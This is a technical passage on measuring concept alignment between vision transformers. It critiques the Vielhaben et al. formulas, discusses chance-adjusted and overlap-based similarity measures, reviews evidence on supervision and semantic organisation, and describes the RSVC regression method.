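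This last step depends on the factor ½. The December 2024 preprint of *Beyond Scalars*, the source of these formulas, omits this factor and uses the plain sum of absolute differences (the L1 distance). Two inputs in different groups are then at distance 2, so every disagreement counts double and the six patches score 0.6. The printed formula therefore does not reduce to the Rand index, although Vielhaben and colleagues state that it does. The score can even be negative, reaching −1 when A puts all inputs in one group and B puts each input in its own. The preprint also sums over all i and j, but the factor in front of the sum is right only if each pair counts once.

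Neither error changes which of two model pairs scores higher, but both change the scores. The abstract of the version Vielhaben and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 no longer mentions the Rand index, so the formulas may have changed. The six patches can quickly test any implementation, including the public code, NLMCD-ALIGN, and the correct result is 0.8. A result of 0.6 would mean that one of the two factors is wrong, and 0.2 would mean that both are.

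Graded scores also bring in cases that the Rand index doesn't have. For example, two inputs that both score (½, ½) are at distance 0, so CBA treats them as fully together. But if the scores are probabilities, as Vielhaben and colleagues interpret them, the two inputs have only an even chance of sharing a concept (assuming independence).

The other case is a noise input, which belongs to no concept and scores 0 on all of them. Two noise inputs are at distance 0 from each other, so they count as belonging together even if they have nothing in common. A noise input and a full member of a concept are at distance ½, halfway between belonging together and being apart. Since HDBSCAN labels a large share of the vectors as noise, this affects many pairs.

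### The distance between two concepts

To find out which concepts agree, Vielhaben and colleagues apply the same idea to one concept from each model. For concept c of A and concept k of B, the distance is

d(c, k) = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} | |a(i, c) − a(j, c)| − |b(i, k) − b(j, k)| |

No factor of ½ is necessary here, because a single score already differs by at most 1 between two inputs. In the six-patch example, the distances are:

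| | B: {1, 2} | B: {3, 4, 5} | B: {6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: {1, 2}** | 0 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| **A: {3, 4}** | 8/15 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| **A: {5, 6}** | 8/15 | 3/5 | 1/3 |

The Hungarian algorithm picks the diagonal, which is the sensible pairing. But in the middle column, {3, 4} and {1, 2} are both at distance 1/3 from {3, 4, 5}, even though {3, 4} shares two patches with it and {1, 2} shares none.

This is because d depends only on which pairs of patches a concept separates, not on which patch in each pair belongs to the concept. A concept and its complement separate the same pairs, so the distance between them is 0. The complement of {1, 2} is {3, 4, 5, 6}, which differs from {3, 4, 5} only at patch 6. {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} therefore disagree on the five pairs that include patch 6, and the distance between them is 5/15 = 1/3. Similarly, {3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} differ only at patch 5, so they disagree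 on the five pairs that include it, and the distance is again 1/3.

Ignoring the labels makes sense for a complete grouping, where it doesn't matter which group is called "1". But the two sides of a single concept mean different things. For a stripes concept, one side contains the patches with stripes and the other contains everything else.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any two all-or-nothing concepts. If they differ on s of the N inputs, they disagree about exactly those pairs in which one input is among the s and the other is not. There are s(N − s) such pairs, so

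d = 2s(N − s) / (N(N − 1)).

The concept distance is 0 at s = 0, rises to a little over 0.5 at s = N/2 when N is large, and falls back to 0 at s = N. A distance of 0.5 is therefore close to the worst possible value, whereas the overall disagreement, 1 − CBA, can reach 1.

Near-complements are a problem mainly when concepts are large. Suppose both models have two concepts, one for animals and one for everything else. All four distances are then 0, so the Hungarian algorithm may pair animals with everything else. This error should be uncommon with the longer lists that NLMCD produces, because few of their concepts cover close to half of the inputs, but small concepts cause a more serious error.

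### Rare concepts look alike

Two rare concepts differ on few inputs even when they share none, so the distance between them is small. Among 10,000 inputs, two concepts that cover ten each without overlap differ on s = 20 inputs, and their distance is 0.004. Two concepts that cover 1,000 inputs each and share 900 of them are a good match by any ordinary standard, but they differ on 200 inputs, and their distance is 0.039, about ten times as large. On the 315,770 vectors that Vielhaben and colleagues use, two unrelated all-or-nothing concepts of the minimum size, 50 vectors, would be only 0.0006 apart.

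A distance of 0.004 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the two concepts, and any fixed cut-off for a "shared" concept will accept almost every pair of rare ones. A rare concept that only one model has will also appear to have a close match in the other, so a search for model-specific concepts can miss it.

Concept size can also lead to the wrong match. Suppose A has a concept for dog heads that covers 100 of the 10,000 inputs. B has a broader dog concept that covers these 100 and 200 more, and an unrelated concept for traffic lights that covers 50 other inputs. Dog heads and dogs differ on 200 inputs, which gives a distance of 0.039. Dog heads and traffic lights differ on only 150, which gives 0.030, so traffic lights count as the better match for dog heads.

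The same problem arises with graded scores, though the numbers are less clean. If two concepts both score near 0 on almost all inputs, then for almost all pairs of inputs both score differences are near 0, and so is the difference between them. A small distance between rare concepts therefore doesn't show that they belong together. For the concepts that Vielhaben and colleagues match between DINO and MAE, the images have to show this.

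### The parts do not add up to the whole

The concept distances do not add up to the overall disagreement, so the distance for a pair of concepts is not that pair's share of it. In the six-patch example, the overall disagreement is 0.2, but the nine concept distances add up to about 3.87 and the three on the diagonal to 0.67. Halving the diagonal sum to account for the factor ½ in D still gives 0.33.

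The excess comes from patch 5, the only patch that changes groups. A puts it with 6, and B puts it with 3 and 4. Both models separate it from patches 1 and 2, so its pairs with those patches count as agreements in the Rand index. They count as disagreements in the concept distances, because A separates 5 from 1 by its third concept and B does so by its second. Unlike the overall score, the concept distances depend on which concept separates two patches, so a large distance between two matched concepts doesn't show how much of the overall disagreement they cause.

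Vielhaben and colleagues claim that the concept distances give an upper bound on the overall disagreement, which is weaker than an exact sum. This also fails in some cases. Suppose that in model A, input i belongs to concept 1 and input j to concept 2, while in model B, i belongs to the only concept and j is noise. The distance between the inputs is 1 in A and ½ in B, so the overall disagreement is ½. But each of the three concepts scores 1 for one input and 0 for the other, so all concept distances are 0. Copying each input a thousand times lowers the overall disagreement only to about ¼, and the concept distances are still 0.

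The bound can fail without noise too. Let A give two inputs the scores (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾), and let B, which has four concepts, give them (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). Every score differs by ½ between the two inputs, so again all concept distances are 0. The inputs are at distance ½ in A and 1 in B, and the overall disagreement is ½. The inputs differ on four concepts in B and only two in A, which affects the overall disagreement but not the separate concept distances.

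There is a version of the bound that always holds. Add empty concepts, which score 0 on every input, to the shorter list until both have the same length, and then pair the lists one to one in any way. The triangle inequality gives

1 − CBA ≤ ½ Σ d(c, partner of c)

where the sum runs over all the pairs, including those with an empty concept. In the example with noise, A's leftover concept is at distance 1 from an empty one, so the bound is ½, which is exactly the overall disagreement. For the six patches it is 0.33, against a true value of 0.2. If the sum is small, the two models must therefore agree well overall, though the reverse does not follow.

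### How much agreement arises by chance

A high CBA is only informative if unrelated groupings would score lower. Suppose two models sort a large number of inputs into 100 equal groups each, entirely independently. A given pair of inputs is together in either model with probability 0.01. The models agree if it is together in both or apart in both, which has probability

0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802.

Two unrelated groupings thus score about 0.98. With ten groups each, they would score 0.82. *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) notes that the Rand index approaches its upper limit as the number of clusters grows, and that its expected value for two random groupings isn't constant.

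The varying chance level can reverse a ranking of which models are most similar. Suppose model A has 100 equal groups. Model B has ten groups, each made by merging ten of A's, as if B had concepts for "dog" and "car" where A has concepts for individual breeds and makes. Model C has 1,000 equal groups unrelated to A's. A and B disagree only about pairs that B joins and A separates, which are 0.10 − 0.01 = 9% of all pairs, so they score 0.91. A and C score 0.989. C therefore scores as more similar to A than B does, only because C has many small groups.

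This is a real risk for CBA because HDBSCAN chooses the number of concepts separately for each representation. It also affects the test on neighbouring layers described earlier, since a layer with many small concepts has an advantage as a partner for every other layer. The size of the effect depends on how much the number of concepts differed between layers.

Noise lowers the chance level. Suppose each model leaves a random half of the inputs as noise, independently of the other, and divides the rest into many small all-or-nothing concepts. In each model, about a quarter of the pairs consist of two noise inputs (distance 0), half consist of one noise input and one member of a concept (distance ½), and nearly all the rest are members of different concepts (distance 1). For two unrelated models, the average difference is 0.375, which gives a CBA of about 0.63, compared with 0.98 without noise.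 A raw value of 0.84, the agreement between repeated NLMCD runs, would therefore be below chance without noise but well above chance when half the inputs are noise.

### Adjusted indices

The standard remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance and rescale the rest:

adjusted index = (RI − E) / (1 − E)

where RI is the Rand index and E its expected value for random groupings. Identical groupings still score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. For the 100 independent groups above, E is 0.9802, so a raw score of 0.985 becomes 0.24 and a raw score of 0.990 becomes 0.49. A difference that looks negligible in the raw index is a quarter of the usable range. In the example with breeds and makes, B's adjusted score is 0.17 and C's is 0, which is the right order.

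E depends on the random model, which is the rule for drawing groupings at random. Hubert and Arabie, who introduced the adjusted Rand index in 1985, kept the number and sizes of the groups in both groupings fixed and assigned the objects to them at random. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) adds two alternatives. One draws from all groupings with the same number of groups, whatever their sizes, and the other draws from all possible groupings. For the six patches, the adjusted index is 0.44 with Hubert and Arabie's model, 0.50 with only the number of groups fixed, and 0.48 with all groupings allowed. Six patches are too few to make much of these differences, but they show that an adjusted value has to be reported with its random model.

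Fixed sizes are the natural choice for comparing vision transformers. The question is usually whether two models' concepts match better than they would if the same concepts were scattered over the images at random, not whether the concepts have similar sizes. But a similarity in sizes may be real, and this correction removes it.

Graded scores need their own random model. DeWolfe and Andrews (2023), in *Random Models for Fuzzy Clustering Similarity Measures*, compared several on synthetic and benchmark data and found that they behave differently enough for the choice to affect how reliable the results are. The *FuzzyClusteringSimilarity* package, documented on JuliaHub, computes an adjusted index for graded groupings with a choice of four random models. Three of these draw scores from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the fourth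 shuffles the existing scores.

NLMCD's scores usually add up to less than 1, because the remainder is the estimated probability of noise. Adding this remainder as an extra column brings each input's total to 1 and puts a noise input at distance 1 from a member of a concept, instead of ½. However, the extra column treats noise as one more concept, so the index rises when two models classify the same images as noise. Recomputing the index without the inputs that either model classifies as noise shows how large this effect is.

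Adjustment can fail for some combinations of index and random model. *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (2026) derives conditions that guarantee good behaviour and gives examples that violate them, including one in which the adjusted index never rises above 0. A new variant of CBA with a new random model therefore needs testing on cases with a known answer, such as two identical models and two unrelated ones.

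### Overlap measures

An adjusted CBA is still a single number for two models. For individual concepts, the simplest fix is to ignore the inputs that neither concept covers. The Jaccard index does this by dividing the number of inputs that both concepts cover by the number that at least one covers. It gives 2/3 for {3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, and 0 for {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Dog heads score 1/3 with dogs and 0 with traffic lights. Two rare concepts with no inputs in common also score 0, as do a concept and its complement. For graded scores, the usual equivalent takes the smaller and the larger of the two concepts' scores on each input, then divides the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones.

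*A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers* (DeWolfe, Prałat and Théberge, 2026) builds a complete measure from the Jaccard index. Each group's score is its highest Jaccard index with any group in the other grouping. The measure averages these scores within each grouping, giving larger groups more weight, and then averages the two results. For the six patches, A's groups score 1, 2/3 and 1/2, with a weighted average of 0.72. B's groups have the same scores but different sizes, so their weighted average is 0.75. The overall value is 0.74.

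The measure has a separate term for outliers, which correspond to noise in HDBSCAN. This term is the Jaccard index of the two models' sets of outliers, weighted by the share of inputs they make up. An input that both models leave out therefore counts as agreement about noise and cannot make two concepts look similar. Groups may also overlap, so a patch with both stripes and fur can belong to more than one.

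To check for bias, DeWolfe and colleagues compared a grouping of 1,024 objects into eight groups of 128 with random groupings into more and more equal groups. A good measure should fall almost to 0 when every object has its own group, and theirs does. Its formula gives 1/128, or about 0.008, at that point, while the unadjusted Rand index is 0.88. They also note that the unadjusted Omega index, an older pair-counting measure for overlapping groups, has the same weakness.

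Because the score matches each concept separately to its best partner, several concepts can share the same one. Separate muzzle and paw concepts can both be matched to the other model's single dog concept, so neither looks model-specific for lack of a partner. However, the score does not show whether the unmatched part of a concept lies in one other concept or is spread over twenty. DeWolfe and colleagues consider these cases equally dissimilar, but the distinction can matter when comparing models. If a concept is divided cleanly in two, the models differ in level of detail, whereas scattered inputs suggest that the other model doesn't have the concept.

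The Jaccard index has a chance level too, and it is high for large concepts. If two independent concepts each cover half of the inputs, their expected overlap is a quarter of the inputs and together they cover three quarters, which gives 1/3. Dog heads and dogs also score 1/3, although the second concept contains the first.

### Shuffling the inputs

A permutation baseline estimates the chance level directly for any of these measures. The researcher keeps model A's scores fixed, randomly reassigns model B's rows of scores to the inputs, and computes the measure again. Shuffling preserves the size of every concept, the spread of its scores, the share of noise, and the overlap among B's concepts, and removes only the link between the two models. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the values that these concepts would produce if the models were unrelated.

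For the concept distance, a simple adjusted score is 1 − d/d₀, where d₀ is the average distance after shuffling. The results for the examples with 10,000 inputs are:

| Pair of concepts | Distance d | After shuffling, d₀ | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs each, 900 shared | 0.039 | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| Dog heads (100) and dogs (300) | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.48 |
| Dog heads (100) and traffic lights (50) | 0.030 | 0.029 | about 0 |
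| 10 inputs each, none shared | 0.004 | 0.004 | about 0 |

The ranking is now sensible, and the two pairs at distance 0.039 get quite different scores. Even with shuffling, though, a concept and its complement get an adjusted score of 1, because the distance between them is 0. Applying the baseline to the Jaccard index instead of the concept distance handles both concept size and complements.

Shuffling whole images, with all patches kept in their places, gives a fairer baseline than shuffling single patches. Patches from one image tend to have similar scores, and shuffling single patches destroys this structure, which has nothing to do with the link between the models. This makes the real result look more exceptional than it is.

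The researcher also has to repeat the search for partners in each shuffled copy and compare the real best scores with the shuffled best scores. This is because when each concept of A is matched with the best of 200 partners, the best score will be higher than a typical one even after shuffling. If none of 200 concepts had a counterpart, a cut-off that only 5% of the shuffled concepts exceed would still admit about ten false matches, so a stricter cut-off is advisable for long lists.

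## What the method finds in four vision transformers

Vielhaben and colleagues applied their method to a supervised classifier, CLIP, DINO and MAE. All four are ViT-B/16 networks (ViT-Base with patches of 16 × 16 pixels), so they all have 12 layers and the same token width. They differ in both training objective and training data, so a difference between two of the models may come from either. CLIP learned from captioned images, whereas DINO and MAE learned from ImageNet without its labels.

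### Where each model changes

Comparing each layer of a model with every other layer gives a 12 × 12 table of alignment scores. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the scores form two blocks, with the split around layers six and seven. Layers agree well within a block and less well across the split. If concepts changed at a steady rate, the scores would fall evenly with the distance between layers. The supervised model changes later and more abruptly, between layers nine and ten.

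The scores don't show what changed, so Vielhaben and colleagues also measured how closely each layer's concepts align with the ImageNet labels and with the tokens' locations in the image. Early concepts may partly group tokens by location, because tokens from the same corner receive the same position vector whatever they depict. Concepts near the output may follow the labels, because a classifier has to separate classes there. If location alignment drops and label alignment rises at a split, the model has moved from grouping tokens by location to grouping them by content. If neither changes, the split must reflect something else, such as a shift from textures to object parts.

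Vielhaben and colleagues also tracked the number of concepts in each layer. Label alignment is hard to interpret without this number, because a layer that merely splits its tokens more finely can score higher by chance.

The remaining measurement is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the vectors vary locally. On a curve, doubling the radius around a vector roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside it, while on a surface it roughly quadruples that number. The circle of cars from earlier has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even inside a 768-dimensional space. A change in intrinsic dimension between two layers suggests that the shape of the representation has changed, and not only the way HDBSCAN divides it into clusters. A representation with a high intrinsic dimension is also harder for UMAP to fit into fewer dimensions.

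The supervised model's abrupt change falls close to the late layers that UMAP embeds poorly, so it could be an artefact. But evidence that doesn't depend on UMAP suggests that late layers of supervised models do change. *Spec²R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) compared DINO with three supervised ViT-B/16 models, DeiT-III, DeiT-Distilled and FlexiViT, by measuring how well the region that the CLS token attends to overlaps with the outline of the main object. DeiT-III's overlap was 43.8% at layer 8, better than DINO's best layer, but only 17.0% at the last layer. Between their best layer and their last, the other two supervised models' overlap fell by 19 and 21 percentage points, while DINO's fell by 8.

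The exact layer is less certain. Wróbel and colleagues saw the disruption begin at layer 5 in DeiT-III's patch tokens. A break between layers 9 and 10 may well be specific to the classifier that Vielhaben and colleagues chose.

### Concept atlases

A concept atlas is a map of the concepts in one layer. It places concepts with similar vectors close together and colours each one by the most common ImageNet label among its images. A layer is semantically organised if concepts with related meanings are neighbours, for example if terriers, hounds and spaniels share one region and vehicles another. A layer can separate its concepts cleanly without being semantically organised, as when terriers lie among trucks and teapots.

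Majority labels work well for concepts that match a single class. But suppose a stripes concept has 400 images, with 120 of zebras, 90 of tigers, and the rest from classes such as shirts and awnings. The atlas colours it as "zebra", although 70% of its images show something else. If the concept lies between animals and clothing, a sensible place for stripes, it looks like a misplaced zebra. The colours therefore make models that organise images by object class look better than models that organise them by texture, lighting or viewpoint.

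The layout is a more serious weakness. UMAP preserves large distances poorly, and whether the group of terriers lies near the group of hounds depends partly on those distances. A person judging the atlas by eye may be judging UMAP's arrangement of the groups more than the model's.

A numerical test could avoid relying on the layout or on judgement by eye. For each concept, a researcher could take the ten nearest concepts in the original 768 dimensions, count how many belong to the same broad category, and compare that count with the result for shuffled categories. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test for models like CLIP. It averages the vectors of each class, repeatedly merges the closest classes into a tree, names the branches, and checks whether the tree is a plausible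 hierarchy of categories. Although the models tested were trained on captions, those that classified images more accurately without task-specific training tended to produce less plausible trees.

### How a concept forms

A concept formation graph traces a concept in a late layer back to the most similar concepts in earlier layers, then traces those back in the same way. Vielhaben and colleagues use "apple" as an example. Coloured surfaces and round outlines in the early layers might lead to a concept for round fruit in the middle layers, and then to one for apples. If the apple concept had no close match before layer 10, it would have appeared late, probably by splitting off from a much broader concept.

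The links show that concepts are similar, not that one causes another. An apple concept and a leaf concept in neighbouring layers may be similar because apples and leaves appear in the same photographs. To show that the model builds "apple" from "round fruit", a researcher would have to remove the "round fruit" concept from the earlier layer and check whether the apple concept weakens.

Ranking links by the pair distance also favours small concepts, as with the dog heads and traffic lights earlier. A small, unrelated concept could displace the fruit concept as the apple's closest predecessor, so using a formation graph requires checking the images at every link.

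### Agreement between models

Concepts match more closely across models in early layers than in late ones. This is expected, because early tokens are still close to the pixels, which are the same for every model, and because differences in training objective have the most influence near the output. Some of the early match may have little to do with learning, since concepts that partly follow a token's position in the image would match even if the models had learned nothing similar. An untrained vision transformer would be a useful baseline.

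DINO and MAE agree more with each other than any other two models do. This may be because neither uses labels or captions, or because both, unlike CLIP, learned from ImageNet images, which the comparison also used. Training CLIP on ImageNet images with captions, or DINO on CLIP's images, would help to separate the two explanations.

The most similar models of the four can still differ greatly. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from two patch tokens whether the patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. At the best layer, the probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large and only 76.3% on an MAE of the same size, a large difference on a basic property between two self-supervised models. DINOv2 was trained on more data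 than DINO and with an extra objective, so the gap between DINO and MAE could be smaller.

The individual matches are more informative than the overall score. At layer six, Vielhaben and colleagues find close matches between DINO and MAE concepts, including one for blurriness and one for zebra stripes. The blurriness match is more interesting because no ImageNet class corresponds to it, so by grouping blurred patches, both models have picked up a property that the labels don't describe. Detecting blur is plausibly useful for both training objectives, because DINO is trained to recognise an image across different crops and MAE is trained to predict missing pixels, including how sharp they are.

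The zebra-stripe concept corresponds closely to a single ImageNet class, so it is probably rare. Rare concepts lie close together even when unrelated, so this match depends on both sets of images visibly showing the same stripes.

The same pairing includes matches at a high distance, which should not count as shared concepts. These tend to involve broad concepts, because two all-or-nothing concepts have to differ on about 5% of the inputs, or nearly 17,000 vectors, to reach a distance of 0.1. The most distant matches therefore mostly show where the models group common visual content differently.

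### CLS tokens and patch tokens

These comparisons can give different results for the CLS token and the patch tokens, which Vielhaben and colleagues analyse separately. The difference arises because the supervised classifier, CLIP and DINO compute their losses from the CLS token, while MAE computes its loss from reconstructed patches. In the first three models, the patch tokens affect the loss only through their influence on the CLS token. Their values after the last layer don't affect the loss, because no attention step follows.

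DINO's loss trains the CLS token to stay the same when the crop changes, which suits features of the whole image. It does not directly train patches on two different dogs' ears to resemble each other. A concept for "indoor scene" may therefore be clear in the CLS tokens and absent from the patch tokens, and the reverse may be true for "ear", so a single list of DINO's concepts would hide the difference between the two kinds of token.

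DINO's patch tokens develop useful structure even though its training has no loss on individual patches. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) removes parts of that training one at a time and measures keypoint matching. This is the share of marked points, such as an animal's eye, that a model's patch tokens correctly locate on another object of the same kind. Standard DINO, which uses two large and eight small crops of each image, scored 32.0%. A version with only the two large crops scored 31.2%. Training the CLS token to agree across two views is apparently enough to organise the patches, at least at the moderate scale of these experiments.

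This also counts against the simple explanation that the supervised model's late patch tokens are poorly organised because its loss isn't computed on them, since DINO's loss isn't either. The difference must come from what each loss trains the CLS token to do, or from the data and training recipe.

### Does supervision reduce semantic organisation?

Vielhaben and colleagues' broadest conclusion from the atlases and alignment scores, stated in the abstract of the published version, is that "increased supervision tends to reduce semantic organization in learned representations". Later work supports the narrower claim that label-supervised models often have less orderly patch tokens than DINO, especially in late layers. It does not support a general decline in semantic organisation from self-supervision through captions to labels.

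The original evidence is weak for such a broad statement. The four models cover only three levels of supervision, with two models at the lowest level and one at each of the others. A random ranking of the four would put the two self-supervised models first, CLIP third and the classifier last in 2 of the 24 possible orders, or about 8% of the time. The differences in training data and UMAP's poor embedding of the classifier's late layers further weaken the evidence.

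Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that classification may push similar classes apart, which is plausible given the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a husky and gives "husky" a probability of 60%, "wolf" 35% and "truck" 0.1%. The loss pushes down each wrong class's score in proportion to its probability, so it pushes 350 times as hard against "wolf" as against "truck". It also gives no reward for keeping huskies near wolves. A model that placed all its classes equally far apart could classify perfectly without having a region for dogs.

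But the push weakens as the model improves. Once the probability of "wolf" falls to 1%, the push is 35 times smaller than before. Huskies and wolves also look alike, so they can become easy to tell apart and remain each other's nearest neighbours. How far apart they end up depends on training and has to be measured.

The best support comes from patch tokens. In *Spec²R*, Wróbel and colleagues took the three directions in which an image's final patch tokens vary most and measured how quickly the values along them change from one patch to the next. These changes became smoother through the early layers of DINO, but rougher in the supervised models. The roughening came mainly from the MLP steps, and the attention steps had no such effect.

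In *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, Bridge, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect within a single model. They trained a vision transformer first to fill in masked parts of images, then to classify images. The classification stage collapsed spatial structure that the patch tokens had already acquired. Since the same network went through both stages, differences between published models can't explain the result. But the network had only 5 million parameters, compared with about 86 million for ViT-Base, and Bridge and colleagues restrict their conclusion to small models.

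Further results from Wróbel and colleagues suggest that labels themselves are not the cause. They continued training the supervised models with penalties on growing roughness, on changes in the orientation of the patterns, and on departures from the original predictions. They updated only the MLPs and the final classifier, for about 1,300 steps of 64 images, or roughly 6% of one pass through ImageNet. The keypoint scores in the table are from the SPair-71k benchmark. "Objects found" is the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which grouping the patch tokens correctly located an object.

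| Model | Keypoints matched, before → after (%) | Objects found, before → after (%) | Change in ImageNet accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 27.0 | 57.4 | – |
| DeiT-Distilled | 27.4 → 28.4 | 52.6 → 54.4 | −0.1 |
| DeiT-III | 19.6 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 35.7 | −0.4 |
| FlexiViT | 22.2 → 24.1 | 11.1 → 41.0 | −0.3 |

Even before the extra training, DeiT-Distilled matched keypoints slightly better than DINO and came close to it in finding objects. The three supervised models differ from each other much more than the best of them differs from DINO, so the result of a comparison with a single supervised model, like Vielhaben and colleagues', depends heavily on which model is used. The gains after so little training also show that a classifier can keep nearly all its accuracy with much better organised patches. Part of the gain in finding objects may come from smoother tokens, which are easier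 to group, but keypoint matching, which compares different images, also improved.

The training methods rank differently on other measures. In Li and colleagues' same-object test, the supervised ViT-Large reached 84.2%, CLIP 82.9% and MAE 76.3%. The model with the most supervision therefore beat one with none, although DINOv2 still did best. The supervised model's signal peaked 39% of the way through the network, compared with 78% for DINOv2-Large, which again suggests a loss in later layers. But the test measures grouping within an image, so a model could do well on it without placing huskies near wolves.

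*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) comes closer to testing the original claim. It compares DINOv2 with a supervised ViT-Base on 12 broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as birds, vehicles and furniture, and measures how well the best single column of the representation separates each group from the rest. The score is AUC, the probability that a random member of the group gets a higher value than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The supervised model did better on 9 of the 12 groups. On dogs, it scored 0.76 and DINOv2 scored 0.67. If supervised training on 118 separate dog classes had scattered the dogs, one would expect DINOv2 to score higher.

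The comparison tests only single columns, so it would miss "dog" if DINOv2 encoded it just as clearly in a direction that combines many columns. The supervised model also has an advantage on groups made from ImageNet's labels, because it was trained on those labels. The result still contradicts the idea that classification training generally destroys broad categories.

Newer models provide some evidence about captions, the other half of the claim. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether models group images of written words by meaning. They placed each word on 96 background photographs, subtracted the representation of the same photograph with a scrambled patch in place of the letters, and averaged the differences. Noun purity is the share of a noun's ten nearest neighbours that belong to the same one of six categories,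 such as animals or food. "Capitals found" is the share of country names whose capital is among the ten nearest words.

| Model | Training | Noun purity | Capitals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | none | 0.183 | 2% |
| MAE-Base | images only | 0.182 | 0% |
| DINOv2-Base | images only | 0.179 | 0% |
| DINOv3-Base | images only | 0.194 | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B | images only | 0.308 | 60% |
| CLIP-Base | images and captions | 0.297 | 55% |
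| SigLIP 2-Base | images and captions | 0.318 | 18% |

Among models of the same size, those trained with captions are clearly better organised by meaning on this test, while MAE and DINOv2 are no better than an untrained network. The 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 does as well as CLIP without any captions. The largest DINOv2 model, with about a billion parameters, was still no better than an untrained network, so size and training data evidently matter as well as supervision. Captions often repeat text visible in the image, so their advantage on written words may not carry over to photographs of objects. Gjølbye and colleagues did not test any model trained on class labels.

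A cleaner test would keep the architecture and images fixed and change only the supervision. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) comes close. It trains the same vision transformer either to classify images or to produce captions through a frozen language model, then tunes both versions to tell bird species apart. Training on captions did not improve accuracy, but the type of supervision still affected how the representation related to annotated parts of the birds. This supports Vielhaben and colleagues' premise that models with similar accuracy can be organised differently. But the experiment has no self-supervised version, so it can't show whether adding supervision reduces organisation.

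## Testing whether one model can predict the other's concepts

Instead of matching two lists of concepts, RSVC uses linear regression to predict one model's concepts from the other model's whole representation.

### From crops to a similarity score

Kondapaneni and colleagues apply RSVC to one class at a time. For "barbell", they collect 100 images that the first model classifies as barbells, correctly or not, to include the concepts behind its mistakes. They cut each image into 16 evenly spaced crops of 64 × 64 pixels, because a crop is more likely than a whole image to show only one thing. They then enlarge each crop to the model's full input size. The model processes each crop separately, and for a vision transformer they keep only the CLS token. These outputs form a matrix A with 1,600 rows, one per crop.

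They then factorise A ≈ UW with ten concepts. For vision transformers they use Semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the concept vectors W but not in the coefficients U. After doing the same for the second model, they pool the two sets of images and recompute both models' coefficients on all the crops, keeping the concept vectors fixed.

The last step is a regression. Let uᵢ be the first model's coefficient for one concept on crop i, and aᵢ the second model's vector for the same crop. The regression finds the weights w that minimise

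(1/n) Σ (aᵢ·w − uᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and λ = 0.1. This L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Without it, the regression could easily overfit, because a ViT-Large vector has 1,024 columns and some classes provide as few as 80 crops. Kondapaneni and colleagues fit five regressions on different parts of the data, average their weights, and predict the coefficients on new images. The correlation between predicted and real coefficients is the cross-model concept similarity.

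The penalty can also give a concept a low score when the information is present but spread thinly over many columns. Suppose a concept is the sum of m independent columns with equal weights, so that each column correlates with it at 1/√m. In the formula above, the penalty removes every column whose correlation is below λ/2 = 0.05. Once m exceeds 400, no column is left and the concept seems to be missing, although a regression without the penalty would predict it perfectly. (Common software halves the squared error, which lowers this limit to 100.) Columns in real models are correlated, so the limit there is not sharp.

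### Both directions and a baseline

Suppose model A encodes stripes and fur, and model B encodes only stripes. A can predict B's one concept perfectly, so testing only whether A predicts B would reveal no difference. Testing whether B predicts A would reveal one, because B fails to predict fur. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore run every comparison both ways.

Even a model's own representation does not predict its concepts perfectly. One reason is that the coefficients can't be negative. If the representation's value along a concept vector, x, is normally distributed, the coefficient may equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best linear prediction from x then correlates with the coefficient at only about 0.86, so a score of 0.80 from another model would be close to the maximum for this concept.

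To measure this ceiling, Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each model's concepts from its own representation, and call the result same-model concept similarity. These scores were much higher than the cross-model scores, so the regressions generally work. But in some vision transformers, a few important concepts were hard to predict even from the model's own representation, so a low cross-model score for one of these concepts is weak evidence that the models differ.

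They also computed a score that takes less computation, the highest correlation between a concept and any single concept on the other model's list. The regression score was usually higher. One would expect this if models often divide the same information differently, but the regression can also use information that the ten extracted concepts leave out.

### The pink square

To create a test with a known answer, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on NABirds, a dataset of bird photographs. They pasted a 20 × 20 pixel pink square at random positions on some of the images. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of one class, a duck called the common eider, so it helped to identify that class. For the second, it appeared on half the images of every class, so it carried no information about the label.

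They then put the square on every eider image and compared the networks. Only some crops contain the square, so a concept for it can be separated from other eider concepts. The first network had such a concept, and the second network's similarity to it was about 0. Concepts for the bird's black-and-white pattern and for water had high similarity, so the low score was specific to the square.

This shows that RSVC can find a large, isolated difference. The case is easy, though, because the square looks like nothing else in the photographs and one network's training strongly favoured encoding it. The second network may still encode the square, but too weakly for the penalised regression to detect.

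In further experiments with ResNet-18, two networks trained on NABirds from different random seeds had very similar concepts. Adding photographs of cars to one network's training data greatly increased the number of dissimilar concepts, and pretraining on ImageNet increased it the most. Leaving out 169 classes of waterbirds had surprisingly little effect on concept similarity, although accuracy fell from 34% to 25% even after the final classifier was retrained on all classes. Networks can therefore predict most of each other's concepts even when their accuracy differs considerably.

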